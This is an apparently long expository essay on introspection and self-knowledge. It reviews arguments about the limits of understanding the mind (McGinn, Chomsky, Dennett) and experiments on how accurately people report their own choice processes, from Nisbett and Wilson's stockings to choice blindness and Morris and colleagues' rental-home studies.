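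Suddendorf writes in *The rise of the metamind* that children begin to reflect on their own mental states at about four. They therefore act on their uncertainty roughly two years before they can think about it as uncertainty, and other people can teach them during that time.

### Learning what a feeling of doubt means

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, propose that people learn much of their explicit metacognition, the kind they can report, from one another through teaching and imitation, much as they learn to read. They accept that infants may inherit a capacity for automatic monitoring. Reading also draws on something inherited, since it uses parts of the brain that evolved for recognising small objects, but people still have to learn it.

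Heyes and colleagues argue that a child must first learn to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear. Even adults sometimes confuse them. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face changed people's confidence in an unrelated judgement. In another, a drug that blocks noradrenaline, a chemical involved in bodily arousal, made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Heyes and colleagues suggest that a coach teaches this skill by telling a nervous athlete that she is excited rather than unprepared, and that parents teach it when they play peek-a-boo.

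People must also learn to interpret these feelings. They usually judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to read. But when experimenters showed them false statements that were easy to read and true ones that were hard to read, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Schoolchildren learn something similar when teachers warn them that an obvious answer in a multiple-choice test may be a trap.

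The remaining skill is broadcasting, or expressing confidence in a way that others understand. Partners have to agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", and on roughly how likely someone is to be right when she says either. Bahrami's pairs did this when they settled on their scales.

There is good evidence that people can learn these skills. Training in metacognition helps schoolchildren with reading and mathematics. Adults who received feedback on their confidence in a visual task also judged their confidence better in a memory task, so the improvement was not limited to the task they trained on. In another study, researchers randomly assigned people to mindfulness training or nutrition advice, and those who meditated became better at judging their own memory. These results show that other people can improve or redirect a person's self-monitoring, but not that someone who grew up without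 such help would lack it.

Heyes and colleagues also suggest that cultural selection has shaped metacognition. In cultural selection, learned practices spread because they work, whether or not anyone knows why. If some families taught their children to judge their own certainty well, and those children did better and had more imitators, the teaching would spread without any genetic change. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for learning.

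Heyes and colleagues point to differences between cultures. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand expressed more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But this is a difference in bias, which is how confident people are overall. Cultural selection for good self-monitoring would have to act on sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A man who is 90% sure of everything has high confidence but no sensitivity. In 2020 Heyes and colleagues knew of no studies comparing sensitivity across cultures, and no twin studies of how much it depends on genes. Even a clear difference between cultures would not show that better practices had spread at the expense of worse ones.

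They propose more direct tests. If cultural selection has been at work, people with high sensitivity should be better at teaching it. Researchers could also train some people on a visual task, have each of them work with an untrained partner on a memory task, and see whether the partners improve. If the hypothesis is right, people may have acquired much of their skill at self-monitoring without genetic evolution, so we cannot work out how much self-knowledge they have from a premise about natural selection alone.

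### Knowing how well and knowing how

People can have all these kinds of self-knowledge without knowing how their minds work. Two fielders running for the same ball only need to know which of them is more likely to catch it, and each can call out accordingly. Shea and colleagues observe that people are "wildly incorrect" about the information their brains use to catch a ball, but can still play better together by telling each other how confident they are.

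People can also teach each other to use their minds better without knowing much about how they work. If someone trying to name as many animals as possible runs out of ideas, a friend can suggest going through farm animals first and then pets. The advice works even if neither of them knows how the brain stores animal names.

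## Whether an ability that was not selected for is out of reach

Knowing how the brain stores animal names would probably not have helped our ancestors survive. Pessimists infer that such knowledge may be beyond human minds. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) find an evolutionary version of this reasoning in the psychologist Steven Pinker's work. Natural selection tends to produce solutions to an animal's immediate problems that use few resources. If our ancestors did not need to understand the whole universe to reproduce, Pinker sees no reason to expect that our brains can understand it.

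### Abilities that came as by-products

People can have an ability that was not selected for, and reading is a clear example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so natural selection had little chance to favour the ability. Daniel Dennett's *Chomsky Contra Darwin* quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote that the brain "did not get big so that we could read or write". Reading is a by-product of abilities that selection did favour, such as recognising small objects and understanding speech.

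With outside help, abilities that arose as by-products can go far beyond what a brain can do alone. Few people can divide 7,392 by 28 in their heads, but on paper people can work out how many times 28 goes into 73, subtract, bring down the next digit, and repeat until they reach 264. Each step is easy, and they don't have to remember the earlier ones because they have written them down. *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991) remarks that without such help our brains probably couldn't grasp even long division, let alone calculus. To develop quantum theory, physicists also needed instruments that detect what the senses can't, and teachers who passed on earlier discoveries.

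Human brains did not evolve to discover their own origins, but people discovered them anyway, as Boudry points out in *Human intelligence* (2019). Boudry and colleagues make a similar point by imagining alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes, because they evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. The aliens would have been wrong, because people came to understand it with much the same biology.

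These cases refute the claim that people can never acquire an ability that selection did not favour. But they are all successes, and if there are truths that no human could ever think of, nobody could list them as failures. So the examples don't show that any particular truth about the mind is within reach.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky regards success in science as partly luck. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), he calls the natural sciences "a kind of chance convergence" between what human minds can do and what is more or less true of the world. He divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Rats, for example, can't learn a maze that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction, however long they train, because they lack the concept of a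 prime.

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls it a truism that human understanding has limits. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, a mind can learn from limited evidence only if it considers some explanations and ignores others. A hunter who gave equal weight to every possible explanation of a footprint would never find the deer. The physicist David Deutsch holds that scientists' potential progress is unbounded, but Chomsky replies that an infinite range can still leave things out, just as the infinite set of English sentences leaves out every Greek sentence.

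In his review of Chomsky's book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob observes that this argument makes it likely that human understanding has limits but does not show where they are. Jacob also questions Chomsky's idea of an inborn "science-forming faculty", which would limit the theories people can think of much as inborn grammar limits the languages a child can acquire. Children acquire language without explicit teaching, but people learn science from teachers and develop it by arguing with each other. Chomsky notes that humans can't navigate as ants and bees do, but can sometimes match them with instruments. People may therefore be able to find out things that their brains could not work out unaided.

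Chomsky suspects that choice is a mystery. Scientists have learned a lot about how someone reaches for a cup, he says, but hardly ask why she reaches for it instead of doing something else. If he is right, our inability to explain choice could limit models of cognition as well as theories of consciousness. Even so, he recommends that people keep studying the mind, in the way chemists studied how substances combine. In the eighteenth century the chemist Joseph Black advised his colleagues to take for granted that some substances tend to combine, and to establish the laws of combination before trying to explain them. They did so, and had a rich theory long before physicists explained the chemical bond in the twentieth century.

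### McGinn's argument from cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains how brain activity produces conscious experience. He then argues that people can't discover P either by introspecting or by studying the brain.

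A man with toothache can never learn by introspection how his nerve cells produce the pain, however closely he attends to it. McGinn adds that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. To understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes, someone would have to know what that experience is like, and McGinn thinks no human can. People could therefore never have a theory of every kind of consciousness, even if they had one for their own.

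A surgeon who looks at the brain of a man with toothache will see its shape and colour but not his pain. According to McGinn, the senses present things as arranged in space, and no spatial arrangement of parts could make clear why there is pain. Scientists can infer things they cannot see, but he thinks they do this by extending what they can see, as when they arrived at molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. They also have reason to infer only what they need to explain their observations. Since physical events in the brain have physical explanations, McGinn concludes that people who study only the brain will never have reason to introduce consciousness or P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness.

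He does not think that P is supernatural or even complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, and the theory that explains it may be simpler than many theories people already understand. He thinks we can't grasp it because it requires a kind of concept that we can't form. The strength of his argument therefore doesn't depend on whether selection favoured self-knowledge.

One weakness is that McGinn considers the two routes separately. Researchers can record the man's brain while he reports when the pain starts and stops, and a theory of those results would have to mention pain. McGinn could reply that this yields only a correlation, like a lamp lighting whenever someone presses a switch. But people who notice such a correlation can look for the wiring. McGinn needs to show that nobody could do the same for consciousness, but he relies heavily on our inability to imagine an answer.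 Dennett counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of the argument. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, considers the thesis an intuition rather than an argument, and says McGinn acknowledges this.

### Understanding the question but not the answer

McGinn compares people puzzled by consciousness to monkeys, which can't grasp the concept of an electron. Dennett objects that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons either, and so "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand questions about consciousness. He asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

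McGinn had already imagined a mind that can ask a question but cannot grasp the answer. It can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It might notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when heated, and wonder why, but it could never conceive of the molecules responsible. Such a mind seems possible, but Dennett wanted a real case. Still, understanding a question does not guarantee that anyone can answer it. Anyone can understand what it means for a computer program to stop, but Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Dennett's objection therefore weakens the comparison with animals but does not show that people can answer every question they can ask.

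### Truths that nobody can picture

Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn and Chomsky conflate two limits on human understanding. Under representational closure, people can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world, while under imaginative closure they can form the theory but never grasp it intuitively.

A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, illustrates the difference. Sliding a square in a new direction produces a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction would produce a tesseract. The tesseract has 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. It has 32 edges, 12 from each of these two cubes and 8 joining their matching corners. People can follow this calculation, but probably nobody can picture the result as they picture a cube.

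Quantum mechanics is harder to picture, but its predictions are extremely accurate. Physicists describe the state of a particle with complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, and use them to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. These numbers are not small versions of anything people can see, so scientists are not limited to concepts like that of a molecule, which they formed by imagining visible things on a smaller scale. If McGinn would say that humans are cognitively closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with a successful science. If he would not, then bafflement about consciousness is only weak evidence of closure.

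Intuition can also improve. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill them. Students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics, but experts can often sense that a result is wrong before they check it. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect progress in understanding to get slower and more expensive rather than stop abruptly.

They also argue that anyone who calls a problem permanently insoluble should show that no possible combination of instruments, notation and collaboration could bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could show this, because nobody knows what people will invent. That is a good reason to reject McGinn's certainty, but it does not make success likely, since people may run out of resources before they solve even a soluble problem.

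### Consciousness and cognition

De Léon notes in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem* (1995) that people have to study minds with minds. This alone does not put the mind out of reach. The theorems about self-reference rule out certain guarantees and proofs, and Hayek's limit applies only to complete explanations. McGinn treats the mind as special because of consciousness, and he is much less pessimistic about the rest of it. He thinks people are good at explaining actions in terms of beliefs and desires, and "not entirely out of our depth" with theories of language.

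A model of cognition can succeed without explaining consciousness. Van Aken's program models digestion without explaining why fullness feels as it does, and a model of memory might predict which telephone numbers someone will forget without explaining what forgetting feels like. McGinn's own premise that every physical event has a physical explanation supports this. It implies that the movements of a man's mouth when he complains of toothache have a physical explanation, so a model could in principle predict them without referring to P.

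McGinn wrote that an explanation of consciousness would need a level of description between experience and the physical brain. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already provide one when they describe the mind as software. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher more sympathetic to McGinn, argues in the London Review of Books' *Too hard for our kind of mind* that we can understand how a machine could reason because we can understand how it could compute. But he adds that the better we understand this, the less we see what reasoning has to do with being conscious. If Fodor is right, people could learn to model thinking and still find consciousness just as puzzling.

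### Whether intelligence is simple enough to understand

How hard cognition is to understand also depends on how it works. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010), written to help forecast the development of AI, considers whether efficient general intelligence may follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or may need many special tricks, each suited to a different task.

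People could understand a mind even if it were a collection of tricks. At a debate Dennett hosted in 1978, Chomsky conceded that thinking might depend on hundreds or thousands of improvised gadgets, but said that psychology would then not be "interesting". Marvin Minsky answered that psychology might be like engineering. Engineers can understand a machine with thousands of parts by dividing the work, though this takes longer than learning a few laws.

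Salamon and colleagues first note that programmers can write a general learning method in under 100 lines that would eventually predict any computable source of data as well as any other program could, but it needs infinite computing power. With limited data, no method is best in every possible world. If a learner has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and every sequence of 1s and 0s is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no rule for guessing it does better than chance. General intelligence is therefore possible only if the world has widespread regularities that a learner can exploit.

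They then turn to brain size, which is correlated with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. If intelligence depends on a few principles, evolution might increase it by adding copies of existing brain structures. If it depends on special tricks, adding copies should not work, just as no simple rule can turn the first half of a telephone directory into the second half. But the correlation does not show that extra copies caused the higher intelligence. Species with larger brains may also have new specialised circuits, and good nutrition might increase both brain size and intelligence in individuals. It is also possible to enlarge something without understanding it, as a baker who knows nothing about yeast can make a bigger loaf by using more dough.

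Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, which suggests that it can evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system. However, the vertebrates in this list all inherited the same basic brain, so they are not fully independent cases. Salamon and colleagues add that nervous systems may have required an extraordinary coincidence. Anyone who asks how likely nervous systems were to evolve must live on a planet where they did, so their existence here does not show that they were likely. Different species may also have reached similar abilities through different mechanisms.

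Other evidence is mixed. People are very good at seeing and finding their way but bad at long mental calculations, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. People can then adapt these abilities to new purposes, for example by picturing an abstract problem. Human communities have become more capable through both general innovations, such as the scientific method, and specific ones, such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility and call this conclusion extremely preliminary. Even this may overstate the support, since their best evidence concerns how easily evolution produced intelligence, not how easily people can understand it.

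Since then, engineers have used a few general learning methods to train neural networks that can write software, prove theorems and describe pictures, and have improved them largely by adding data and computing power. This is much stronger evidence that simple principles can produce wide-ranging intelligence, though it does not show that brains use the same ones. Researchers can only partly explain how the billions of learned numbers in these networks work, so producing intelligence may be much easier than understanding the result.

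## Experiments on how well people know their own mental processes

People explain their own choices every day, usually without hesitation. Psychologists can test these explanations by changing something that affects what people do and then asking them why they did it.

### The stockings and the two cords

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) based their doubts about introspection on experiments, including some of their own. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

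Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of objects such as poles, pliers and extension cords. Maier asked people to tie the two cords together, but nobody could reach one while holding the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. When they ran out of ideas, he casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

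Fewer than a third of the participants mentioned Maier's hint, the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Others said the idea had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had first given some people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped them and that the swinging cord had not. Even those who correctly credited the swinging cord may therefore have been guessing.

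The professor may well have pictured the monkeys, but Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that an image that comes to mind while someone solves a problem is not the process that solves it.

### Comparing people with outsiders

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may just know that people usually enjoy parties for that reason. In their account, his only advantage over an outsider is that he can check that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

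If this is right, outsiders should give much the same explanations as the people themselves. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. Some versions described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic results, or mentioned that she had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Some of the women expected to meet her. The women rated her intelligence, her sympathy for others, her flexibility and how much they liked her, and then said how each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such factors would influence their ratings.

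The table shows how strongly the women's reports correlated with the real influences and with the outsiders' guesses. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall perfectly in step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

| Rating | Correlation of women's reports with real influences | Correlation of women's reports with outsiders' guesses |
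|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real influences. Most people take good academic results as a sign of intelligence. For the other ratings, the women's reports barely matched the real influences, yet they agreed closely with the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same everyday theories. They also proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, under which a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

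Nisbett and Wilson did not claim to have shown that people can never report their mental processes accurately. Perhaps people could if someone coached them or interrupted them in the middle of a decision. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

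### Criticisms of the early experiments

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat an objection that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised in 1978. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair whenever it seemed no worse, she would end up with the pair on the far right, because all the pairs were identical. She would have chosen by comparing quality, as she says, and position would have affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

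This objection only partly succeeds. The shopper may have honestly described what she was doing, but she still believed that one of four identical pairs was better than the rest. She also didn't know that she would have picked a different pair if she had started from the right, which anyone trying to predict her choices would need to know.

People may also have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that this problem invalidates Nisbett and Wilson's data. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The experimenter then apologised for the noise and asked whether it had affected their ratings of the film. The noise had no detectable effect, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating. A student could easily have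 taken the apology as a sign that the right answer was yes, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this possibility.

The job-applicant experiment has a different weakness. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could compare only averages and couldn't tell how the spilled coffee had influenced any particular woman. Suppose the spill made half the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and each woman reported her own reaction correctly. The average influence and the average report would both be zero, so an outsider who guessed "no influence" would seem to know as much as the women did, even though no outsider could have guessed which way each woman was influenced. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

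According to Newell and Shanks, later experiments clearly show that people explain their own responses better than outsiders do. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the kinds of decision they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate this evidence, and that we should expect minds to use some information that people can't report.

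### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Researchers can sometimes be sure that a person's explanation of their own choice is false. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. They briefly showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled most of his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, his right hand, controlled by the left half, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that people need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

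The half of his brain that produced this explanation had no information about the snow. He gave a reason that fitted the claw instead of saying that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a sincere but invented explanation of one's own behaviour.

People with intact brains also confabulate. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

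People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13%. Including people who said later that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. Switches between two very different faces were no easier to detect than switches between similar ones. People did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked instead of for two or five seconds, but most still missed the switch. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out people noticing the switch but being afraid to mention it.

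Some people who didn't notice that their chosen photograph had been switched for another gave reasons that could not have been their real ones. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Independent raters found the reasons for switched choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for ordinary ones.

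The same researchers later found the effect with tastes and smells as well as faces. When they switched samples that people had already tried, people detected no more than a third of the switches. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss such switches even when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressures.

In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues present this work as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's, which psychologists had often cited but not developed into a research programme. The newer work avoids the problem with averages because researchers can identify an invented reason in a single person's answer.

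The experiment shows that listeners can't recognise an invented reason by its lack of detail or confidence, because real reasons sound much the same. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent reasons when nobody has switched the photographs, but their experiment does not establish this. A woman who says she chose a face for its dark hair may be right if she really did choose that face.

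### A hundred choices from each person

To measure how often people's ordinary explanations of their choices are right, researchers need another way to find out how each person chose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this by having each chooser make 100 choices. Of the 1,144 people in their five studies, 723 made choices and 421 observed the choices of others.

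In two of the studies, people chose between imaginary rental homes. In another, they chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to describe it afterwards.

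In the classical account of such choices, people give each attribute a weight *w* for how much they care about it. They multiply this by the option's score *x* on that attribute and add up the results:

> *V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

People then tend to choose the option with the higher value *V*. But they often take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, weighting all the attributes they care about equally, or noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much.

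These methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.6 and the kitchen 0.4. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Under the classical rule, A's value is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 and B's is 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66, so she chooses B. If she considers only size, she chooses A. If she considers only which home is better on each feature, and not by how much, A gets 0.6 for size and B gets 0.4 for its kitchen, so she also chooses A.

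The shortcuts can be combined to give six possible methods, including the classical rule. Because a single choice reveals little about a person's method, Morris and colleagues used each person's 100 choices to calculate which method and weights best explained them, with a penalty for methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. They tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

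Only about 40% of people used the classical rule, which weighs every feature. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they may have judged accurate reports to be wrong. For example, suppose the larger homes in a study also tend to have better kitchens, and a woman judges the homes by size alone and says so. A researcher who assumes that everyone weighs every feature might conclude that she also cared about kitchens and that her report was mistaken.

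### How accurate the reports were

After making their choices, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine reported weights with the nine weights that best fitted that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

However, about half of the people in the studies of homes, and 15% of those in the study of films, had used only one attribute, which made their choices easy to describe. Someone who always picks the larger home can get a perfect correlation just by saying that only size mattered, and she may have been telling herself to pick the larger one. These people could have produced a high average correlation even if everyone who weighed several attributes knew very little about how they did it.

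When Morris and colleagues excluded people who chose by a single attribute, though, the average correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People also knew more than which attributes they had ignored, since the correlations for each person's three most important attributes alone averaged 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

People knew less about the method they had used. In the studies of homes, 35% and 36% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, and 47% did so in the study of films. About 17% would have been right by guessing.

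Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the furthest off, with an average forecast of 0.32. The scientists were much better at predicting how many people would report their method correctly, with an average forecast of 36%.

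### Why it matters that people beat observers

In the remaining two studies, each observer saw the 100 pairs of options that one chooser had seen, and which option the chooser had picked from each pair. The observer then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Observers, but not choosers, earned more money for accurate answers.

The choosers were still more accurate. Observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. Choosers were also about a quarter to a third more likely to identify their method correctly.

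These results meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard. If choosers had worked out their weights by thinking back over their choices, or had relied on common knowledge about what people want in a home, observers could have done the same. The choosers must have had some other source of information, and introspection is an obvious candidate. But the observers were fairly accurate too, so some of the choosers' accuracy may not have come from introspection.

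Choosers might also have used other private knowledge, such as memories. A man who remembers hating a small flat could infer that size influenced his choice without having observed how he made it. If such inferences explained the results, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they were not. Observers of similar age and background to the chooser were also no more accurate than other observers. These findings make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Carruthers could add that choosers, unlike observers, had inner speech and mental images to interpret.

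The tables may have made accurate reports easier, because they listed every attribute that could matter. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real influences were noticeable and plausible, and the size of a home is both. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has listed for them. People's accuracy varied greatly, from almost perfect to worse than chance. At most about a quarter of this variation was related to which method people had used, how well the models fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including people's ratings of their own self-insight.

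### Whether people can learn to notice more

Some people may misreport how they made a choice because they weren't paying attention to the process. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) suggests that inattention explains many failures of introspection. In one experiment, people busy with another task failed to notice a gorilla walk through the scene in front of them, though they could easily see it once they paid attention. Morris thinks people may miss events in their own minds in the same way, and that training could help them notice more.

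Training would be necessary because inward attention is much harder to control than outward attention. The events behind a judgement may last only tenths or hundredths of a second, and people have to observe them while also doing the task. When asked to describe their thinking, people tend to slip into justifying or explaining it instead.

Some of the evidence comes from interviews in which an interviewer guides someone through describing a single moment of experience in detail, often for half an hour or more. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues used this method in a version of the photograph-switching experiment, and the people they interviewed were more likely to notice the switches. But describing a choice in detail could help someone remember which face they chose without revealing anything about how they chose it.

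Morris also describes experiments on implicit attitudes, which are automatic good or bad reactions. Psychologists measure them indirectly, for example by how quickly people sort words and pictures. People often deny having the attitudes these tests reveal, but they could predict their results accurately when researchers told them to pay attention to their reactions. People with epilepsy have said that guided interviews helped them recognise when a seizure was coming. Feedback can also improve people's confidence judgements.

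According to Morris, the evidence that people can learn to notice more of their own thinking is "suggestive at best". Many therapists and meditation teachers assume that people can, and their clients and students often report success, but they could be mistaken or have just become better at guessing.

He proposes a test that would be hard to pass by guessing. People tend to like something more after seeing it several times, but they rarely give familiarity as the reason. The effect disappears when they see the same thing several times in a row. Researchers could train people in inward attention and then ask them why they liked various pictures. People with real access to the process should say that familiarity influenced them when the repetitions were spaced out but not when they came in a row. Common sense would be very unlikely to predict this difference.

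### What people can report and what a modeller can use

Many of these results seem less contradictory once we consider what people were trying to report. People's reports are most reliable when they describe what they are thinking or doing, without trying to explain it. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers interrupt people at unpredictable moments during a task and ask whether their minds were wandering. People who say yes have usually made more errors and responded at less regular speeds just before the interruption. People's answers are also related to their pupil size and brain activity, which they could not have used as clues.

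People can often report which considerations they weighed and roughly how much each mattered, especially when they chose deliberately between clearly described options. They do worse with influences that don't seem like reasons, such as the order in which they looked at the stockings they were choosing between.

People can rarely report the computations underlying their judgments and choices. For example, someone might estimate how common murder is from how easily examples come to mind. Morris thinks people could learn to notice that they are doing this, but probably not how their memory finds the examples. Scientists have also proposed several models of how brains make choices, in which support for each option builds up until support for one reaches a threshold. In some, support for each option builds up independently. In others, it also leaks away over time, and support for one option suppresses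 support for the other. A man choosing a home may know that he cared more about size than about the kitchen, but he can't tell by introspecting which of these models describes his brain.

In the studies by Morris and colleagues, the weights people reported giving to different factors contained between 72% and 81% of the information in the weights fitted to their choices. Someone modelling a person's choices can therefore use that person's reports as evidence about which factors to include. Reports could be especially useful when researchers can observe only a few choices, since they needed about 100 to measure someone's weights from behaviour alone.

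The modeller should still check the reports against behaviour, because people may sound just as sure when they are wrong. Experiments are needed to find influences that people don't think to mention, and measurements such as response times can help distinguish between models of the underlying computation. Morris and colleagues fitted the weights without using anyone's reports, so they could model the choices even of people whose descriptions of their own weights were less accurate than chance.

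## Studies of people using things they do not understand

People can choose homes that suit them and still be wrong about how they chose. They also fasten zips and ride bicycles with little idea of how either works. Such gaps in understanding are easier to measure with a bicycle than with a mind, because researchers know how a bicycle works and can check people's answers.

### Zips, can openers and bicycles

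*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and they read an expert's explanation.

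People rated their understanding of devices such as zips lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was smaller for film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people find out whether they know a capital as soon as they try to name it, but they rarely have to explain how a zip works.

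People may also mistake one kind of knowledge for another. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they only want to know which buttons to press. A person who can operate a device may therefore rate their understanding of it highly because they are thinking of how to use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people also feel they know things they could easily look up.

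The fall in ratings is only a rough measure of what people discover they don't know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion, so some of the fall may reflect a general loss of confidence.

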